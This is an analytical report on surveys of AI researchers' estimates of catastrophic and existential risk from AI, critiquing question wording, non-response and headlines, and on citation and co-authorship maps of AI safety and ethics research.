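AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran that survey and three earlier ones with nearly the same questions. Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

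The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to this question with those to two variants of it, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of catastrophe | Even chance of machines outdoing people at every task |
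|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 20% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

On the main question, the median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean only rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can double without a big change in opinion because people tend to answer in round numbers. A few changed answers near the middle can move it straight from 5% to 10%, as in the example with nine researchers.

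Some of the rise may also come from the falling response rate. Suppose 45% of the people who replied in 2023 gave at least 10%. If a third of them had not replied, and only 33% of that third had given at least 10%, the share among the rest would have been 51% without anyone changing their mind. The forecasts for machine abilities moved much further over the four waves and are harder to explain this way. The newest answers also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

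The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts reported a median 5% chance, unchanged from 2016, that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It noted that Zhang and colleagues had found 2% with a similar question. According to Vox, 25% of respondents in 2022 put the chance at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more, so few answers were close to the median.

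For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four venues and wrote to around 20,000 authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied. Of these, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and between 37.8% and 51.4% gave them at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

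### What the wording does

Those figures come from two kinds of question. In the first, respondents assumed that machines would some day outperform people at every task, and divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". People tend to give every option on a list some probability, which could by itself produce a few per cent for extinction. The second kind has no list of options and does not require respondents to assume that such machines will exist. It produces similar medians, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

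That second kind of question has three versions, and AI Impacts randomly assigned one to each respondent. The general version asks about "future AI advances". Another adds "within the next 100 years". The third covers only catastrophes that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Every catastrophe in the third version also counts in the general one, so its probability should be no higher. But in 2023 the third version had a median of 10%, while the other two had medians of 5%. The finding that 51.4% gave at least 10% also comes from the third version, since a majority can't have answered that high when the median is 5%.

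Because the versions were assigned at random, people who got the third one were unlikely to have been more worried to begin with. Mentioning loss of control more likely brought a vivid scenario to mind. A 5% answer therefore partly reflects what people thought of when they read the question.

The forecasts of machine abilities contain a larger inconsistency. In the 2024 wave, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to every occupation becoming automatable until 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts does not know why. Since the wording of a question can move these researchers' forecasts by half a century, they are unlikely to have precise views about extinction either.

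Respondents may also say 5% when they mean something tiny. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower when respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who believes 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as "almost never". This is a good answer to the claim that people round badly, but a weaker one to the possibility that they have no definite probability in mind until a question suggests a scale. Grace also notes that only one study has found such a drop in estimates, and that people may not answer more accurately after considering rare events such as lightning deaths.

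### How far non-response could move the result

In 2023, 85% of the invited authors did not reply. If they would have answered like those who did, the survey is very informative about AI authors. The table shows how the 57.8% figure changes if they would have answered differently.

| Non-respondents who would have given at least 5% | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Half the respondents' rate (29%) | 33% |
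| 49% | 50% |
| The respondents' rate (58%) | 58% |
| All | 94% |

Without assumptions about the non-respondents, the share of all the authors surveyed who would give a probability of at least 5% could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The median stays at 5% or more only if at least 49% of non-respondents would have given such an answer, which is just nine percentage points below the rate among respondents. The finding that many researchers take the danger seriously is more robust, because a third of all the authors would still give at least 5% if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to do so.

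AI Impacts tried to keep respondents and non-respondents alike by offering $50, sending reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Almost everyone who started the survey finished it, and respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. AI Impacts calculates that even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, the median would still be 5%. But that calculation does not account for the 85% who never answered anything.

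The best evidence about researchers who did not reply is indirect. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the median should fall when they are left out. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the topic a particular interest, so AI safety researchers were too few to dominate. Women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and were more worried than average, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

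This makes it unlikely that worried researchers volunteered in large numbers, but people who find the survey pointless may still have stayed away. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions, or about 490 people, left without answering any. If all of them would have given a probability below 5%, adding them to the respondents would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, since some of them were surely just busy, but under it this small group alone is enough to push the median below 5%.

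Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with the others'. This could resolve most of the uncertainty about non-respondents' views. If AI Impacts offered 300 randomly chosen non-respondents $500 each to answer two questions and 180 replied, it would pay out $90,000, about what it paid respondents in 2023. The share of the population whose views are unknown would fall from 85% to about 34%, with a sampling error of around seven points on the new answers.

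### The critics and AI Impacts' answer

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 survey on other grounds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and disliked having to assume that machines able to beat people at every task would be built. His objection to that assumption is a sound reason not to quote the 57.8% figure without its condition, but it doesn't apply to the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which don't have that condition.

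Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it. He said it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. Nobody can tell what a respondent who wrote 10% had in mind. Grace concedes that the outcome is broader than extinction, and that some respondents' comments suggest they were thinking of something else. But a more specific question would not necessarily produce lower estimates, since the version that names a mechanism got the highest median of the three.

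Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES out of its survey. Including them would be sensible but could not change the totals much. If they added 1,000 authors to the 20,000, the new authors would be less than 5% of the population. Mitchell's objection is stronger as a point about expertise, because a survey of machine learning authors gives equal weight to people who study the social effects of AI and people who have never thought about them. Mitchell also ignored the survey invitation, and guessed that senior people with full inboxes would tend to do the same.

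The article also mentions that AI Impacts has received money from funders who promote effective altruism and campaign about existential risk. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that she has written at length against the argument that AI will drive humanity extinct. A funder's interests could still influence which questions a survey contains. AI Impacts publishes its questions, so readers can check them for this influence.

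Dietterich's more basic complaint was that most respondents had not done a careful risk analysis, and that society should pay for one instead. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are rough and that better analysis would often be the right response to them. She defends the survey because people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and because governments must act on somebody's guesses anyway. The survey is good evidence against the claim that nobody is worried. At least 37.8% of its 2,778 respondents, more than 1,000 published AI researchers, gave a 10% chance or more to something as bad as extinction, and this remains true whatever the non-respondents think. The survey is less useful to governments, which would need to know whether 5% is closer to the truth than 0.5% or 50%, because it can't establish that.

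### Other polls from 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a widely reported study from June 2026, seems to find much more danger. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought that if AI development continues as usual, 18 of the 24 each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With practical measures to reduce the harm, they thought the number of such risks would fall to five.

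The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) defines an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. These outcomes are much milder than extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. An expert could give one of these risks a 50% chance of catastrophe and still think extinction impossible, so the study's 10% is not comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts.

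The 18 risks are also hard to combine. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. If the same event would trigger all of them, the chance would be 10%. The risks overlap, since a cyberattack might count under several headings, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 85%, or higher. An assessor could test how seriously the experts meant their answers by asking them directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030.

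IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 with people from 37 countries. Reading others' reasons helps experts notice facts they had missed, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But the final answers are no longer independent. As in Gregory Lewis's example of Adam, Beatrice and Charlie, one person's opinion may count again through the people it influenced, so closer agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

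The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used a definition much closer to that of AI Impacts. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably serious and permanent loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a short Swedish summary, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

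The three professors are 6% of the sample and, as colleagues, may have influenced one another, so their figures show only the top of the range. The people who refused to give a number matter as much, because a median of the remaining answers would describe only those willing to guess. The AI Impacts survey may have the same problem less visibly, since researchers who consider the question unanswerable can ignore the invitation.

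Other pollsters don't ask for numbers, which makes the answers hard to read as probabilities. The magazine Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, nearly two thirds in total. But "plausible" and "risk" both stand for unstated probabilities. A respondent may be sure that such a system would pose a major risk and still put the chance of disaster at 2%.

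*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' main question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were probably trained on published surveys of experts, and their developers' training choices may also affect their answers. They are a poor substitute for human respondents because they would make a deeply divided field look almost unanimous.

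### Does knowing the arguments predict concern?

Defenders of AI risk research often say that sceptics haven't read it. Severin Field tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew and how they reacted to common arguments and objections. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a premise of the classic argument that AI is dangerous. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Still, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of those who agreed had not heard of instrumental convergence.

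Field also found that the experts fell into two camps. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) summarizes the finding, one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and gives catastrophe a low probability, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives catastrophe a high one. The AI Impacts surveys, in which optimists often gave disaster a 5% chance, suggest a more gradual spread of opinion. Both findings could be right, since people can disagree sharply about what AI is and still be unsure what it will do.

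The link between familiarity and concern has at least three possible explanations. The arguments may convince people who read them, people who are already worried may seek out the arguments, or working near AI safety researchers may make someone both better informed and more worried. Field surveyed respondents only once, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A sceptic might also reject the argument behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

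AI Impacts used a similar measure in a much larger sample and found a weaker link. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by respondents who had thought little about them. The two surveys' results may differ partly because people can think a lot about a subject without knowing its literature.

An experiment would be more informative than another survey. Researchers could give a random half of a group the strongest case for the danger and the best objections to it, give the other half material on an unrelated topic, and ask everyone for a probability some weeks later. The closest study so far is a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes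 for persuading others. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The two groups had hardly moved closer together, even though each had heard the other's case.

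## Asking researchers what worries them most

Another way to survey researchers is to ask what worries them, without asking for probabilities. A team from University College London asked AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3% of those who answered mentioned existential risk. Yet in the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. These results can both be right, because a person's biggest worry need not be the worst thing they think could happen.

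### The UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They collected 43,325 articles posted on arXiv since 2020 in four areas of AI, listed the 165,226 authors, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. The published response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

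The respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. They included scientists who use AI in some other field and social scientists who study it, so the sample is broader than the one used by AI Impacts, which contacted only people who had published at leading AI venues. Neither survey is a good guide to opinion inside the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at these companies because the companies now publish less.

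The UCL team published the paper in March 2026, but people responded to the survey before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tech Brew (2025) covered the same survey eleven months before the paper came out, so the article and the paper count as one piece of evidence.

The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found this unhelpful and did it by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, and the published percentages add up to about 137%, so some of the 3% probably named another worry alongside existential risk.

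Existential risk came 16th, with 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%), the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). Seven more categories each received between 3.8% and 4.0%: privacy, poor performance, regulation, alignment and control, concentration of power, inequality, and models that nobody can explain. About 25 more answers would have moved existential risk up to ninth.

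The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Four other categories contain some worries close to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they add up to 12.0%, which would be the largest category. The true share is a little lower if some answers were in more than one of the five, and many of these people may not have had a catastrophe in mind. It would also be unfair to merge only these categories, since worries about how people use AI were divided too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, about twice the share for worries about what AI might do by itself.

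The categories also overlap, because most describe a cause of harm, while existential risk describes how bad the harm would be. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague that kills everyone could fit under either malicious use or existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often two people sorting the same answers agreed, so readers cannot tell how many such answers went into each category. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

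### Researchers and the public

The UCL survey also let researchers tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list. They most often ticked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. These were also the top three for the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The fourth most common choice was reduced social contact for researchers and worse customer service for the public.

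The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading such comparisons too precisely, because their sample was worldwide and the public one was British, though they found no substantial differences between their British respondents and the rest.

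Bao and colleagues, whose study the UCL team describes, asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits separately, and 40.9% thought both were high. The 87% therefore does not mean that researchers consider the risks small. The comparison with the public does not cover the open-ended question, so it cannot show whether the public worries more about extinction than researchers do.

### How both figures can be true

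The UCL survey itself shows how much the form of a question matters. Disinformation was among the three harms that researchers ticked most often, but only 9% wrote about misinformation when O'Donovan and colleagues asked for one worry. The 9% is therefore not the share of AI researchers who think misinformation is a problem.

Existential risk can produce the same pattern. The table describes 100 imaginary researchers. The first column of numbers is loosely based on the UCL results, as if each person had named a single worry. The second column's total of 51 matches the AI Impacts figure, but the split among the rows is invented.

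| Biggest worry | Researchers | Of these, number who give existential catastrophe at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 11 | 6 |
| Misuse | 10 | 5 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 4 |
| Jobs | 7 | 4 |
| Existential risk | 3 | 3 |
| Something else, or nothing | 60 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 51 |

In this group, 48 of the 51 people who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe worry more about something else. One may think the danger will arrive late in the century, if at all, but be almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election. Another may name a problem that comes up at work every week. Conversely, someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance may still worry about it most, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the second column from the first, and the second column's total could be anything from 0 to 100.

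People don't usually worry in proportion to the size of a disaster, so researchers may believe in a 10% chance of human extinction and still name other worries. Plenty of people think a nuclear war is possible in their lifetime and spend more time worrying about the rent. A sceptic could reply that these researchers don't really believe the 10% figure, and that view has some support. The AI Impacts answers shift with the wording of the question, and the UCL result is another reason to suspect that many researchers aren't firmly committed to their 10% estimates.

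O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts question for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for hiding how uncertain they are. They are right that people know their own worries better than they know the future. But a worry combines how likely something is, how bad it would be, how soon it might happen and how much the person has recently heard about it, and nobody can separate these afterwards.

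They also go beyond their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something fairly ordinary in mind. Even so, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to write about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not) and less likely to write about hype (2%, compared with 10%).

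### What an assessor can conclude

The UCL figure is good evidence that in mid-2024, existential risk was not the main worry of most AI researchers who answered. People who wanted the field to treat it as the most important problem had not succeeded. The figure doesn't show whether researchers had rejected the arguments, or even read them.

The AI Impacts figure shows that many researchers accept a weaker conclusion, that a catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously, but it isn't evidence that AI risk research persuaded them. Most of the experts in Severin Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, so many researchers have probably formed their opinions without the field's standard arguments. Neither the UCL team nor AI Impacts asked whether the research was good.

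Some headlines claim much more. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports the share who named existential risk as if it were the share who worry about it at all. Karanam's article is more careful, but the answer given in its full title, "Our survey suggests not", is wrong for the same reason. An accurate headline would be "Few AI researchers name extinction as their top worry".

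Some people exaggerate in the other direction too. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and was not conditional on continued development. An accurate summary would be that the median AI researcher in one survey saw a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster.

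Experts can be alarmed by several risks at once, and asking only for their biggest worry hides this. Researchers can avoid this by asking about each risk separately, as the study by MIT and the University of Queensland did. In Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the top estimate is a one-in-five chance within five years, for AI that gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm. MIT Sloan lists false information among the five most severe harms in that study, alongside AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

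### The Cybernews poll

In an online poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, Cybernews asked which danger would be greatest over the next ten years and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe this century. According to Playtech, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% effects on society such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% misaligned AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. At least about half of those people must have chosen a danger other than misalignment, so the pattern in the imaginary table also occurs among real researchers.

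The 20.4% for misalignment is far above the 3.4% in the UCL survey, but the two are hard to compare because Cybernews seems to have offered a few broad options, while the UCL team sorted open-ended answers into 51 categories. The closest equivalent in the UCL survey is the merged figure of up to 12.0%. Chance could account for nearly all of the remaining difference, because 20.4% in a sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Researchers may also have become more worried between 2024 and 2026, but these two polls can't establish that.

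In the poll's most quoted result, 63.7% of respondents found it very plausible (30.4%) or somewhat plausible (33.3%) that self-improving AI would pose a major risk within five years. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. If Cybernews had drawn the respondents at random, the margin of error would be about nine points, so the true figure for AI researchers could be from 54% to 73%.

The poll's recruitment is a bigger problem than its sample size. Playtech says the participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, and that 43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America. But neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how Cybernews found them or how many people it invited. The poll would be quite informative about a group of 200 invitees, but if Cybernews invited 20,000, the respondents are a tiny minority who may have had unusual reasons to reply.

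An assessor should get the original report and questionnaire from Cybernews before using the poll, because the exact wording matters. Alliancy reports that nearly two thirds of the researchers found a major risk within five years plausible, then adds that those who found it very plausible did so on the condition that AI becomes able to improve itself. About 48% thought AI already had this ability or would have it within two years, but 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Someone in the second group might call the risk plausible if asked to imagine such a system, but implausible if asked what would really happen by 2031.

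Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) puts the most worrying results from a poll of 103 researchers in its headline. A fair headline would have to mention that the researchers were divided. In the long run, 48.5% expected AI to be fairly or very good for humanity, while 29.1% expected it to be bad, including 9.7% who expected it to be extremely bad.

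### A checklist for a better survey

Support for action also differs from worry and belief. In the Cybernews poll, 54.9% wanted to slow or pause the development of the most advanced systems, so some people who gave catastrophe less than a 10% chance must have had other reasons to slow down. In the UCL survey, people who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely both to mention existential risk or alignment and to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

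Survey designers can measure these attitudes separately by asking the same people all of the following questions in this order, so that a question about extinction cannot influence the answer about worries.

- **Priority:** What worries you most about AI, in your own words? How would you divide $100 of research money among the problems on this list?
- **Belief:** What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? What is the chance that people will survive but permanently lose control of their future? (Respondents may decline to give a number, and the report should include how many did.)
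- **Respect for the research:** Which of these five works have you read? How sound is the argument in each one, whether or not you accept its conclusion?
- **Support for action:** Would you support compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models if it delayed each one by three months?

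## Tracing who cites whom

An assessor can trace citations to find out whether AI risk research reaches anyone outside the community that produces it. Citations are better evidence of what researchers use than survey answers are, because a researcher can say in a survey that AI might end humanity without ever having used a paper on the subject.

### Ways to link two papers

The simplest link is a direct citation, in which one paper lists another among its references. Direct citations show who cites whom, so an assessor can see when one field cites another that never cites it back. They take time to build up, so a paper published last month usually has few or none. As with the h-index, a citation from someone who rejects the paper counts as much as any other.

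Bibliographic coupling links papers whose reference lists overlap, and it works on the day a paper appears. According to *On Fractional Approach to Analysis of Linked Networks* (2019), Kessler introduced the method in 1963. Papers with long lists will share some references by accident, so it is usual to correct for length:

coupling = shared references ÷ √(references in one paper × references in the other)

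The result is 0 for papers with no reference in common and 1 for papers with identical lists.

Co-authorship links people who have written a paper together, or papers that share an author. It is stronger evidence of contact than a citation, but it misses people who read each other's work but have never met.

After mapping the links, an assessor can measure homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. This share means little without a comparison to chance. In a network of 90 safety papers and 10 ethics papers, 82% of all possible pairs belong to the same group, so a homophily of 82% would show no preference for linking within groups.

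### A network of six papers

The table describes six imaginary papers, three on AI safety and three on AI ethics. The numbers stand for older works.

| Paper | Group | References |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | Safety | A, 1, 2, 3 |
| C | Safety | A, B, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| D | Ethics | C, 10, 11, 12 |
| E | Ethics | D, 10, 11, 12 |
| F | Ethics | E, 5, 6, 10 |

Only one of the six direct citations among these papers, from D to C, crosses between the groups, so homophily is five out of six, or 83%. Six of the 15 possible pairs are within a group, so chance alone would give 40%.

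Six papers are too few to be sure of the gap, even though it looks large. An assessor can test it by keeping the citations as they are and shuffling the papers' group labels. Six papers can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and only the real division puts five citations inside the groups. A random division would match it 10% of the time, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard.

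Coupling gives a similar total but a different link between the groups. A and B share three of their four references, so their coupling is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75. C and F share works 5 and 6, which gives 2 ÷ √(9 × 4) = 0.33, although neither cites the other. C and F may address the same problem without either team knowing about the other's work. D cites C but shares no references with it, and may mention C only to dismiss it. Seven pairs share references, six of them within a group.

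A shared reference is also stronger evidence that two papers are related if few other papers cite it. Two safety papers that both cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have nothing else in common. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) describes a method called fractional counting, which gives widely cited references less weight. In a simple version, each shared reference counts as 1 divided by the number of papers in the network that cite it. Only C and F cite works 5 and 6, so the link between C and F has a strength of ½ + ½ = 1. A and C also share two references, but three papers cite each of those, so their link is only ⅔. By this measure, C is closer to F, an ethics paper, than to A, which is a safety paper like C.

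### The literature on global catastrophe

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues used coupling with fractional counting to map the whole literature on existential risk and global catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of a disaster that kills a significant fraction of humanity). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing either term and found 3,437.

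About half of these shared few or no references with the rest, so Jehn and colleagues left them off the map. They also discarded very small clusters and documents with weak links. Then they read titles and abstracts and voted to remove clusters whose documents used "existential risk" in another sense, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology.

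AI is the biggest topic, with about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is close behind. The AI cluster shares a particularly large number of references with the foundations cluster, which contains the papers that defined existential risk. Jehn and colleagues think this is because many of the field's early scholars were already interested in AI. The AI cluster also includes papers by critics who think the danger is exaggerated, studies of AI in public administration, and papers on whether digital minds could have moral status, so its share of publications doesn't measure how many authors believe that AI threatens humanity.

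The field has grown from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but it is still concentrated. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. Many of the most prolific authors work or worked at four institutes: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The ten most prolific authors are all men. OpenAlex mostly records universities and not the institutes inside them, so its data can't be used to calculate each institute's exact share.

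Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it could obviously cause a global catastrophe. Researchers had studied it for decades before anyone wrote about "existential risk", and they had their own literature to cite. The lack of citation links between the two groups does not mean that either group's work is poor.

Many critics are missing too. Work by Cremer and Kemp, who argue that the field relies too much on technological fixes and should be more democratic, did not connect to the main network. Neither did work by Schuster and Woods, who make similar complaints. Critics from another tradition tend to cite that tradition, so a map based on shared references can place them outside the debate they are taking part in. Joe Carlsmith's report on the danger from power-seeking AI, one of the best-known works on the subject, was also unconnected, possibly because OpenAlex's reference lists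 are sometimes wrong or missing. Jehn and colleagues searched the unconnected documents by hand and discussed the relevant ones, as anyone who makes such a map should.

They could not do the same for forum posts, which OpenAlex does not list and which they describe as essentially lost to people outside these communities. A map of the academic literature will therefore make AI risk research look smaller, and perhaps more philosophical, than it is.

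### How separate are safety and ethics?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI), Roytburg and Miller studied the division between AI safety and AI ethics. They analyzed co-authorship instead of citations, which they consider a noisy signal, so their paper can show which researchers work together but not whose work they read.

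Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept papers that contained at least one, and had a language model remove those that were not really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords. A score of 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and is mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way and mapped the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

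Homophily, the share of co-authorship links that joined two authors from the same group, was 83.1%. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety authors, 362 joined two ethics authors and 169 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to subject, about 51% of links would have been within a group. The division is therefore real, and Roytburg and Miller's tests with shuffled labels also showed that chance cannot explain it.

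However, that arithmetic leaves no links for mixed authors, who are 51% of the people on the map. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side. If they left out mixed authors, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two groups. If they assigned mixed authors to a side, the figure does not describe collaboration between specialists, although the paper says it does. Either way, it is risky to quote 83.1% as the share of all collaborations that stay within one field.

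The paper's most striking claim is that very few people connect the two communities. Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the second result to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone in this network, whatever they work on, and is very little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

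A less dramatic result is better evidence that the two communities are separate. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. The communities are therefore about a fifth less connected than they would be if subject made no difference.

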